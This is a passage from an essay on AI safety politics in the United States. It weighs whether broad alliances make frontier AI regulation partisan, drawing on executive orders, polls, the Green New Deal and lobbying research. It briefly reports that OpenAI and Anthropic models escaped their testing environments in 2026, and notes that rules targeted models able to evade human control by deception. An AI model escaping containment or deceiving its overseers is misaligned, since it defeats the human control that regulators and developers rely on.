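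Accepting the deal in June probably would not have prevented the summer's incidents. Congress would have needed to pass the law in weeks, and the Commerce Department would then have had to write rules and license auditors before most of the system could work. The delay matters mainly for 2027 and later, when those rules might otherwise have been in force. States can still act in the meantime. Fiefia plans to bring his frontier bill back to Utah's legislature in 2027, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred most of what his bill requires.

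## Does a broad alliance make catastrophic risk a partisan cause?

Waiting for better terms won't help safety groups if Republicans meanwhile come to see frontier rules as a Democratic project. An alliance could cause this fairly easily. Suppose a package contains a rule on racial bias that many Republicans dislike. Their leaders attack the package over that rule, and most of their supporters never learn what else is in it. When someone later proposes the frontier rules separately, these voters associate them with the package and oppose them.

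If partisan coding works this way, we would expect opponents to attack the harm-focused parts of a package, reject the frontier parts along with them, and be more tolerant of frontier rules that stand alone. American policy since 2023 fits the first two predictions fairly well and the third only partly.

### "AI safety" and "woke AI"

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) described this worry on the news site Semafor in March 2024. Google's Gemini model had recently infuriated conservatives by depicting America's founding fathers as Black, and a committee that advises the White House on AI had just held a panel on what "AI safety" should include. Someone who attended told Albergotti that the wider definition mixed political subjects, such as content moderation, with less political ones, such as bioweapons. Conservatives might then hear "AI safety" as "woke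 AI".

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for getting banks to make fair loans. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, also preferred precise terms and thought people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Albergotti agreed, and compared the broad meaning of "AI safety" to asking the federal workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions as well.

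He had only one anonymous source for the "woke AI" prediction, but he also quoted a critic who already felt that way. Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, said the confusion of terms served people obsessed with diversity programmes. But Solana also thought a threat to civilisation was obviously different from the question of who appears in a generated picture of a mechanic. People who follow technology closely may therefore object to a package without turning against its frontier rules, but a voter who has heard only the slogan has less basis for making that distinction.

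Alondra Nelson, who had led the Biden White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, replied that "AI safety" had always been a broad term and that the British government had tried to narrow it. She said the American version included young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers, and that all these issues had some bipartisan support. Her examples are good, since Republican legislators have sponsored many bills on children and chatbots. But her list leaves out racial bias, the subject that had caused the trouble. Whether an alliance makes frontier rules look partisan probably depends on its partners.

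### What Biden's order combined

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, introduced the first federal reporting duties for frontier models alongside policies on race, labour and consumer protection. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) sets out eight principles, including that AI must be "safe and secure" and that AI policy must advance "equity and civil rights". The paragraph on civil rights cites an earlier order on racial equity.

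The frontier duties applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", large, general models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Until the department set other conditions, the duties covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

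These duties and thresholds fill about one page of the order's 36. Someone who wanted to attack the order had plenty of other material.

### How Republicans attacked it

Donald Trump promised at an Iowa rally in December 2023 to cancel the order and, in the same sentence, to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican platform of July 2024 called the order dangerous and accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. It said the party would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" (quoted in R Street Institute, *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*).

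Neither Trump's speech nor the platform mentioned weapons tests or reports on training runs. According to Defense One (2024), the order had by then also led to safeguards for the government's own use of AI and a final rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes. "Leftwing" fits some of these measures, but it is an odd label for a duty to report whether a model can help build a weapon. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, told TIME that everyone should worry if the Trump campaign considered the national security safeguards radical liberal ideas.

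However, the platform's first complaint, that the order hindered innovation, did apply to the frontier duties. In December 2023 the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz criticised efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D". The order's computing threshold was set in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, so he was attacking the frontier section directly. He said his firm would support candidates who agreed with it and oppose those who didn't. TIME reports that Trump said in June 2024 that the "tech guys" in California had given his campaign $12 million. His running mate, JD Vance, had ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit AI regulation, according to Fortune (2024).

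Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, offered another explanation. He called the platform a predictable reaction to a president who had tried to make AI law by decree. His point would also apply to a frontier-only order, because any president can cancel a predecessor's order without a vote.

### What survived January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 Biden actions he cancelled that day, so the revocation is weak evidence about the effect of the order's civil rights provisions. Trump might also have revoked a Biden order that covered only frontier AI.

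Three days later, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order (Federal Register, 2025). His new order called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He again spoke about the harm-focused parts, but removed both those and the frontier duties.

The practical loss was smaller than it sounds. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, but Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Biden administration never published a final version. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that agencies had already finished much of the order's other work, such as recommendations and reports, and that this work would probably stay in place unless the agencies replaced it.

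Some of the work continued under new instructions. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI, keeping testing and impact assessments for high-impact uses but removing most of the language on equity. In May, Trump ordered a revision of the rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which Biden's order had started. The new administration thus kept some parts of both agendas and dropped others, including the compulsory frontier reports.

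### Why two safety institutes changed their names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test advanced models. Both institutes had new names by mid-2025.

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced in February 2025 that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Three days earlier, Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and Kyle's Labour government may have wanted to please Washington. But the institute had had a fairly narrow purpose since the previous, Conservative government announced it, as Nelson complained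 in 2024, so ruling out work on bias was a smaller change than it would have been in the United States.

The American institute initially covered a much wider range of subjects, from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, according to Albergotti. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

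The renamed centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and works with AI companies through voluntary agreements. The administration went further in separating the two agendas in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It told the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risk, and told the centre to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* notes that Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" the same month.

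People who fear that catastrophic risk will become a partisan cause can point out that the word "safety" fell out of favor in Washington within months of the change of government, as Albergotti's source had predicted. But the officials who rejected the word kept much of the technical work. They had evidently come to dislike certain terms and subjects, though they did not see tests for bioweapons as left-wing.

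### How frontier oversight came back

In June 2026 Trump created a new federal review of frontier models. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw it as a major change of course. The texts of the two presidents' orders differ a good deal.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
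| Models covered | Mainly those above 10²⁶ training operations | Those the director of the National Security Agency designates for their cyber abilities |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| Dangers in the definition | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Measures on equity, jobs and consumers | Many | None |

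The later order is stronger in one respect, because officials can learn more by examining a model than by reading the developer's account of it. But a company can decline to take part, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or approval before release. The order also does not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but has only ordinary cyber capabilities.

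The main cause seems to have been Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. Anthropic had given a limited group of organisations access to it in April. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes months of argument between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model, and the 30-day limit was a compromise.

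Trump had refused to sign an earlier version on May 21. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). That version was voluntary, dealt with security and had no equity provisions, but he still objected that it might slow American companies down. Removing harm-focused items from a frontier policy doesn't satisfy people who object to slowing AI development.

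The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, finds that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. It also describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. The change of vocabulary may have made it easier for a Republican president to bring back part of a policy he had cancelled. Safety groups had kept their alliance with unions and child-safety campaigners throughout, and the administration still acted once it saw the danger itself.

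### Would it have happened anyway?

Republican frontier AI bills have also met opposition, which suggests that left-wing allies are at most part of the explanation. The White House called Utah's HB 286 unfixable, although the bill had a Republican sponsor and no provisions on bias or layoffs.

The pseudonymous commentator titotal thinks safety advocates have very little influence over which political side their cause becomes associated with. In titotal's view, AI's promoters have chosen the political right, so opposition to AI will end up on the left, which already distrusts big business and favours regulation. titotal argues that if safety advocates don't accept this, another left-wing movement against AI will probably form and leave them behind. titotal also finds it contradictory to believe both that AI will transform nearly every part of society and that careful wording can keep it out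 of party politics.

If titotal is right, the advice in the essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* can't achieve its purpose, because even if advocates kept quiet about every other subject, Republicans would still come to oppose them. Refusing allies would then be the worst choice, since safety groups would lose the left's help without gaining support on the right.

The argument explains Horowitz's donations and the White House's letter to Utah quite well. It explains less well why nearly every Republican senator voted in 2025 to remove the moratorium that the industry wanted. Technology executives have money and access in Trump's party, but they don't control its voters or all its politicians. Elon Musk and populist Trump supporters were fighting publicly over visas for skilled foreign workers before the inauguration.

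The companies' position has also changed since titotal wrote. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development, and Sam Altman and Musk expressed support. Trump replied two days later that the government already had enough authority and that restrictions could help China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. He kept opposing new rules even though these industry leaders were willing to slow down, so his own views and his rivalry with China now seem to matter at least as much as the industry's wishes.

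A commenter on Transformer's article about broadening the movement disagreed that the left is AI safety's natural home. They thought that joining AI safety to a "lefty-activist omnicause" would make it a partisan issue and would never move a right-wing administration. They expected the populist right to be horrified by mass unemployment and extinction if advocates described them in terms that fit its priorities. The commenter's example was Trump supporters' resistance to Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell federal land, which the Utah Republican withdrew in 2025. That episode shows that Republican voters can stop a Republican's proposal, but not that they would do so over AI. Fiefia's primary win in Utah is at least consistent with the idea that they would.

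Two letters from House members in the summer of 2026 allow a small comparison. Both came after OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from their testing environments.

On August 10, Greg Casar and Delia Ramirez led 19 House members in asking for hearings with the chief executives of AI companies. In their letter, they also warned that AI could displace millions of workers. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* describes the signers as Democrats. On September 15, Don Beyer led a letter asking for laws on AI oversight, security and transparency. It covered only threats to infrastructure, the financial system and other institutions. Three of its ten signers were Republicans, according to the list in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

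The contrast fits the worry about broad alliances, but the letters had different leaders as well as different contents. Casar is a prominent progressive and may not have asked any Republicans to sign. Beyer's Republican signers included Jay Obernolte, who was already working on a frontier bill with Lori Trahan. Republican leaders were unmoved in any case. Speaker Mike Johnson had just said that Congress was less qualified to write AI rules than the people building the technology, according to *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* in Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

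### Do voters disagree by party?

Republicans and Democrats mostly give similar answers to questions about AI risk in the polls below, which suggests that the public doesn't yet see it as a partisan issue. TIME reported a June 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger AI safety rules. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025. Gallup surveyed about 3,100 that spring with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American technological leadership.

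| Pollster and date | What people chose or said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach" is better than moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI" | 75% | 75% |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | The government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
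| Pew, June 2025 | The growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |

The wording of the questions makes some of this agreement easy. Few people would reject a "careful controlled approach". Gallup's question combines AI safety with data security, so a respondent might have been thinking of stolen passwords. Pew asked how people felt about AI in daily life, which could mean anything from chatbots to job losses. None of these questions described a frontier bill or named the politicians behind it.

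Republicans and Democrats were equally worried about AI, but Pew found that they already disagreed about whether to trust the United States to regulate it effectively. About 54 percent of Republicans did, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. Trump was president at the time, and people often trust a government more when their own party runs it.

All three polls came before the Hugging Face break-in and the 2026 campaign. They show that voters had not divided over AI risk in general by mid-2025, when safety groups were already working in a broad alliance against the moratorium. They can't show how Republicans would respond to a frontier bill after their party's leaders had spent months attacking it.

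### What happened to the Green New Deal

Climate policy shows how quickly that can happen. In *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal*, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) compared two national surveys of registered voters. In the first, in December 2018, 82 percent of voters had heard nothing about the plan. The researchers described it as a ten-year programme of clean electricity, better infrastructure and job training, and asked whether voters supported it.

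| | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All Republicans in support | 64% | 44% |
| Conservative Republicans in support | 57% | 32% |

Between the surveys, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced a resolution on the Green New Deal, and conservative media attacked it for weeks. Republicans who often watched Fox News had heard more about the plan and tended to support it less. Support among Democrats barely changed.

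The Green New Deal resolution bundled clean energy with health care, housing and guaranteed jobs. But the survey's short description left out health care and housing, and the researchers used the same description both times, so Republicans became less favourable to identical text. They may have learned about the other items from the news and disliked them, or they may have learned whose plan it was. The surveys can't separate these explanations. The difference matters a great deal because a safety group can leave health care out of its bill but can't stop a well-known Democrat from supporting it.

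Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) tested the content of such packages more directly in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US*. They showed almost 2,500 Americans pairs of climate packages and randomly varied the parts to estimate each part's effect on support. Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee raised support.

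That is good evidence against the idea that extra demands always drive people away. It is less reassuring about whether they make a cause partisan, because average support can rise while the parties move apart. Suppose Democrats and Republicans are equally numerous, and a frontier AI bill has the support of 70 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans. Adding a jobs programme raises Democratic support to 90 percent but lowers Republican support to 40. Average support rises from 60 to 65 percent, but the gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 50. That change would suit a group planning a state referendum but not one that needs Republican senators.

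The participants also saw the packages without party labels or attack advertisements, like the voters of December 2018, who had not heard of the Green New Deal but liked it when it was described to them. The two studies are compatible because social policies can make a package more popular at first and also give its opponents more to attack later.

The 20-point fall in four months is probably the most useful number for AI policy, because it shows how little a favorable early poll protects a proposal. Most voters know as little about the FRONTIER Act as they once knew about the Green New Deal. But the comparison exaggerates the danger in other ways. Americans had been divided over climate for decades before 2018, so Republicans already knew their side when the plan appeared. Republicans have no settled position on frontier models, and members such as Obernolte and Josh Hawley have put their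 names on frontier bills. The Green New Deal had no Republican sponsors to vouch for it.

### The new caucus

The number of such Republicans has grown. On November 19, 2026, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members will develop and endorse bills and arrange briefings after AI incidents. The announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), concentrates on catastrophic misuse, loss of control and national security, and doesn't mention bias or jobs.

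Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among the 26 founding members and considers that notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Adding the three co-chairs brings the caucus to 29 members, eight of them Republicans. Three of the eight represent Utah, where the White House had opposed HB 286 nine months earlier.

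Members of the caucus have very different ideas about AI. Casar has sponsored a bill to pause its development, Yvette Clarke has worked for years on algorithmic discrimination, and Obernolte supported the moratorium on state laws. The Republicans joined alongside these Democrats, so the presence of left-wing members did not by itself make the subject unacceptable to them. The narrow agenda may have helped. Moran said that AI "should not be a partisan issue" and that the caucus would look for "targeted" policies.

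However, joining a caucus doesn't commit anyone to a vote. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Whitesides told Politico he wanted the caucus to be a "conduit" for refining legislation and bringing it to the House floor. Republican members' votes for a bill that the president opposes would be much stronger evidence of bipartisan support than their membership is.

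### A Democratic Congress and a Republican veto

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in November and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. From January 2027, Democratic leaders will decide which bills get hearings and floor votes. House Democrats could pass a frontier AI bill without any Republican votes.

Trump could still veto it. If every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, so the 259 House Democrats and 56 Senate Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. The caucus has eight House Republicans. Even with majorities this large, it still matters a great deal whether a bill is seen as partisan, because one that only Democrats support can pass the House but not the Senate.

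A Democratic majority may also make the problem worse. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, the government's use of AI for surveillance, and the administration's approval of chip sales to China. The chip investigation would cover Trump's dealings with Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. If the same committees question AI companies about escaped models and the president's staff about Nvidia, Republican viewers could easily see all the hearings as an attack on Trump. Separate hearings with a Republican co-sponsor would reduce that risk.

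Support for chip export controls also shows that Republican leaders will accept some limits on AI. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to replace him as Speaker in January, both supported adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill. Those restrictions are meant to hold back China, while a frontier law would mainly restrain American companies. Advocates could also present rules against the theft of model weights as a way to hold back China, since it is one of the likely thieves. Audits or a duty to report dangerous behaviour would be harder to present that way.

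Democrats now hold 30 governorships and fully control six more state governments than before, so more frontier AI laws will probably follow. The first ones passed in California, New York and Illinois, which all had Democratic governors and legislatures. If every new law also comes from a Democratic state, Republicans will have reason to call frontier AI regulation a Democratic policy, whoever the safety groups' allies are. One such law in a Republican state might do more to prevent that than several in Democratic states.

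## Can a broad alliance back a narrow bill?

Groups with little in common can support the same frontier-only bill while keeping their own agendas. A union might write to a committee to support audits of frontier models, then go back to its campaign on layoffs. A safety group would gain an ally without merging with it. Whether this is a good strategy depends on how much varied supporters help a bill and what they expect in return.

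### Agreement without shared reasons

AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas set out a theory of such cooperation in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term "incompletely theorized agreement", which means agreeing on a practical measure without agreeing on the principles behind it. In Sunstein's example, two people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, one for the animals' sake and the other because a rare plant might yield a medicine.

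Stix and Maas proposed that researchers worried about present harms and those worried about the long term cooperate on selected policies while keeping their distinct perspectives. They suggested protecting the integrity of public discourse, which would appeal both to someone worried about misinformation at the next election and to someone who thinks a confused public will handle much more powerful AI badly.

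In a conflationary alliance, as Critch describes it, members believe they agree because they use the same word. Members of a broad alliance behind a narrow bill know that they disagree, but they support the same policy text. They are therefore less likely to be unpleasantly surprised after the vote. But agreeing on the text doesn't settle how they should respond to a proposed amendment. Suppose a union and a safety group both support audits, and a committee offers to keep the audits but limit them to workplace uses of AI. The union might accept, while the safety group would have lost nearly everything it wanted. Partners would need to decide beforehand which amendments would end their support.

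### Do varied supporters help a bill in Congress?

Most bills in Congress die because no committee takes them up. In a 2020 *Journal of Politics* article, Geoffrey Lorenz, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, studied whether a bill's supporters affect its chance of being taken up. An earlier version of the study is in his 2017 dissertation, *Prioritized Interests*. He examined 4,757 bills from the five Congresses that began between 2005 and 2013, using records from Maplight, a non-profit that collects the public positions of companies, unions and campaign groups.

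Lorenz counted how many different industries and causes, from a standard list of 430, stood on each side of a bill. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a doctors' association, a health insurer and a consumer group count as three. He subtracted the opponents' count from the supporters' to get the bill's "net interest diversity". He then tested whether this number predicted a markup or a committee report, which sends the bill to the full chamber. His model adjusted for other influences, such as the sponsor's party, the number of cosponsors and the number of groups lobbying.

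The chance of committee action was 9.3 percent higher when diversity was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. (His coefficients suggest he means percentage points.) The same difference in the number of supporting organisations, net of opponents, was associated with a 10.8 percent decrease. Campaign contributions from the interests on each side made no reliable difference.

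A shift that large means adding about 18 kinds of interest, which few safety groups could manage. Lorenz's coefficients allow a rough estimate for a smaller effort. His model uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a bill already has more supporters than opponents, each extra organisation subtracts 0.0125 and each new kind of interest adds 0.0331. Five new supporters from five new industries or causes would add 5 × (0.0331 − 0.0125) = 0.103. Committees reported about 21 percent of the bills in Maplight's records. If a bill started with that chance, those five supporters would raise it to about 23 percent, while five more organisations of a kind already on the list would lower it to about 20 percent.

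These effects are small and may not be causal, since varied groups might join a bill because it already looks likely to advance. Lorenz doubts this because he sees no reason why new kinds of interests would consistently join the supporting side. Maplight also concentrated on bills in the news, which may not be representative of all bills. Committees reported only about 7 percent of all bills in the period.

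Lorenz's explanation is that committee chairs have little time and want to spend it on bills that can go on to pass. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, he argues that varied groups can reach different legislators, so a chair can take their joint support as a sign that a bill could pass. His examples are two Republican bills from 2017. The health care bill failed, and its opponents were far more varied than its supporters. The tax bill passed even though its opponents outnumbered its supporters, who were more varied.

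Lorenz counted every group that publicly took the same side, whether or not the groups shared staff, met, or endorsed each other's bills. His result therefore supports recruiting varied backers for a frontier bill, but it gives no reason to adopt their agendas.

Lorenz also found that the diversity of a bill's supporters mattered more under divided government and for bills from the majority party. For minority-party bills, the association was too weak to distinguish from chance. Government will be divided from January 2027, when a Democratic Congress faces President Trump. On this pattern, a frontier bill led by Lori Trahan, whose party will be in the majority, would gain more from varied supporters than one led by Jay Obernolte, whose party will be in the minority.

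### What changes when an issue becomes prominent?

AI drew far more attention in 2026 than most of the subjects in Lorenz's sample ever did. In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, tested whether such attention changes the value of a mixed coalition. She examined 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. Unlike Lorenz, she studied groups that were actively working together, and she looked at whether they got the policy they wanted.

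Coalitions that combined different kinds of interest were significantly more successful than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less successful on quiet issues. Junk had expected this for two reasons. Policymakers have more to fear from an unpopular decision when many organisations are watching, so they value evidence of broad support more. Members of a mixed coalition also have a stronger incentive to overcome their disagreements when they face a lot of competition.

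Many groups have lobbied on preemption, so it is a busy issue by this measure, and Junk's findings suggest that a varied alliance helps there. But she measured activity among lobbyists, not interest among voters, so an election about data centres doesn't make the licensing of AI auditors a busy issue. Perhaps a dozen specialists will care how quickly a developer must report stolen weights, and a safety group may do better on that question with a few like-minded partners. The same bill could therefore need a small alliance during drafting and a broad one at the floor vote.

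Cooperation doesn't benefit every partner equally, either. In LSE's *Success through cooperation* (2019), Junk reports that sharing information and coordinating strategy can help a group succeed, much as spending money does. She theorizes that poorly funded advocates gain the most, while rich ones gain less and bear more of the costs. Safety groups are poor compared with the technology industry, but some have wealthy donors and may be the richest member of an alliance with parents or artists. Those groups should expect to pay for much of the joint work.

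### Did the bill succeed, or its contents?

A committee could mark up a frontier bill and remove its audit requirements. Lorenz would count that as a success because he measured whether a committee acted. Junk comes closer to measuring content, since she examined whether coalitions got their preferred policy. But a coalition's shared position isn't the same as each member's top priority, and she did not track individual provisions from draft to draft. The two studies help estimate a bill's chance of advancing, *p* or *q* in the earlier calculation, but they provide almost no evidence about *r* or *s*, the share of frontier content that survives.

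The concessions may even come before the endorsements. If a sponsor removes a liability rule before introducing a bill, more business groups may endorse it, and the bill will have both varied supporters and a better chance of passing. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz estimated how moderate or partisan 1,007 bills were and found that moderate proposals advanced more. If moderate bills also attract more varied supporters, some of the apparent benefit of diversity comes from asking for less. The history of SB 1047 and SB 53 would fit that explanation.

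Federal rulemaking provides a better test of whether coalitions influence the content of policy. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied comments that organisations signed jointly on nearly 350 proposed rules from 2005 to 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but did not favour coalitions for being bipartisan or dominated by business. This evidence about specific requests matters for AI because a federal frontier law would leave an agency to write many of the details. A union and a safety group that agree on nothing else could sign one comment asking that auditors be independent of the companies they inspect.

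### Four forms of cooperation

Groups can cooperate without merging by signing a statement with a single demand, building separate organisations for separate constituencies, supporting each other's bills, or adding a small provision that wins an ally. The table shows how the four fears about broad alliances apply to each form.

| Form | Loss of frontier text | Drain on political capital | Veto by allies | Partisan coding |
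|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-demand statement | None until someone drafts a bill | Low | Very weak | Low if prominent signers come from both parties |
| Separate organisations | Depends on each group's own bill | More groups to staff and fund | Weak, since each can accept its own deal | Lower, unless shared donors link them |
| Parallel bills | Low, but the frontier bill may fail alone | Moderate, if support must be mutual | Moderate | Depends on the partner's bill |
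| Small additions | Fairly low, if the addition makes few enemies | Low | Moderate, if the ally leaves when its clause goes | Depends on the addition |

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence is the best-known example of the first form. In it, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. An introduction listed several dangers, including economic obsolescence, loss of civil liberties and extinction, and signers did not have to say which one worried them.

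Those signatures make the demand hard to dismiss as left-wing, and the signers come close to forming the single-issue coalition that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. But signing takes little effort and commits nobody to a vote. The statement also does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how the public would show its support. A bill would have to settle both points, and the signers might well disagree about them. More than a year later, Congress had not enacted the ban.

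PauseAI US requires its members to support a single demand. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that it welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks the climate movement's many groups stay united because they all want to slow and reverse warming, but she is unsure whether AI campaigners could agree on a comparable goal.

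Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, is more pessimistic. He expects people who badly misunderstand the situation to overwhelm any alliance with wider anti-AI groups, and mentions disputes over how much water data centres use. Partners can back the same demand for different reasons, but factual disagreements are harder to contain when they testify together, because a legislator who catches one witness exaggerating may discount the other.

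### Separate organisations and the case of Encode

Leicht would give each constituency, such as workers, artists or young people, its own organisation to speak on the AI issues its members already care about. He thinks narrow groups are harder for other causes to take over, and that a scandal in one would do less damage to the rest. He also cites research on protest as evidence that vocal activists can help moderates as long as the public can tell the two apart.

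His model is Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded as Encode Justice in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose California's Proposition 25. The ballot measure would have replaced cash bail with assessments, often by algorithm, of whether a defendant was likely to flee or commit another crime. Voters rejected it that November. The winning side was also an alliance whose members had different reasons. Some civil rights groups feared biased algorithms, and the bail bond industry feared for its business.

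Encode went on to campaign against deepfakes and other harms to young people. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, which in California means that it formally backed the bill as an outside organisation and worked with its author. It later dropped "Justice" from its name and co-sponsored SB 53. A group that began with algorithmic discrimination had become one of the main supporters of frontier AI laws. People who worry about dilution fear a shift from catastrophic risk towards present harms, but Encode shows that a group focused on present harms can also take up catastrophic risk.

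Leicht praises Encode for combining its youth identity with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Encode now works on a wider range of issues than that suggests, from school deepfakes to bioweapons, but it kept each bill narrow. A legislator could support its work on frontier models without taking any view on bail.

Allies in separate organisations are less able to veto each other's positions. Encode, for example, welcomed the FRONTIER Act despite ARI's objections. The drawback is that a bill's sponsor can quote whichever group is easiest to please.

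Opponents may also suspect that the same people are behind separate groups. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, which had filed a court brief supporting Musk's case. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that OpenAI wanted Encode's private communications about SB 53 as well as information about its connections to Musk. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Leicht's proposal would work better if the new groups published their donors from the start and did not all depend on the same few.

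### Parallel bills and small additions

Allies can each promote their own bill and publicly support the other's. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047 while he was also considering AB 2602 and AB 1836, two bills the union had promoted to restrict digital replicas of living and dead performers. Newsom signed the union's bills on September 17 and vetoed SB 1047 twelve days later.

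The arrangement protected the actors' bills from SB 1047's powerful opponents and brought SB 1047 a well-known supporter without changing its text. But it also let the governor sign the actors' bills while vetoing SB 1047. Legislatures can prevent this with a clause, called a tie-bar in Michigan, that lets one bill take effect only if another becomes law. However, each tied bill then faces the other's opponents, as the parts of a broad package do. SAG-AFTRA would have been foolish to accept such a clause in 2024, since the veto would have blocked its own bills too.

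Sponsors can instead add a small provision to the frontier bill. SB 53's plan for the CalCompute cluster could benefit universities and smaller companies, and it imposes no duty on AI developers. The plan presumably made the bill more attractive to Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors. It also added little immediate cost, because the cluster can go ahead only if the state funds it later.

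Whistleblower protection may be an even better addition. Unions understand it, and a teachers' union supported that part of Connecticut's SB 5. It also makes the frontier rules work better, because an employee may be the first to learn that a company is ignoring its own safety plan. A hiring rule would be much riskier. It might bring in civil rights groups, but it would also set employers against the bill, as happened in Connecticut and Colorado.

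The number of additions matters as well as their content, because a bill that gives each of ten allies a section becomes a broad package. An ally may also care only about its own section and keep supporting the bill after legislators remove the audits. A safety group can guard against this by asking partners to commit in writing to the two or three frontier provisions the group considers essential.

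### What allies expect in return

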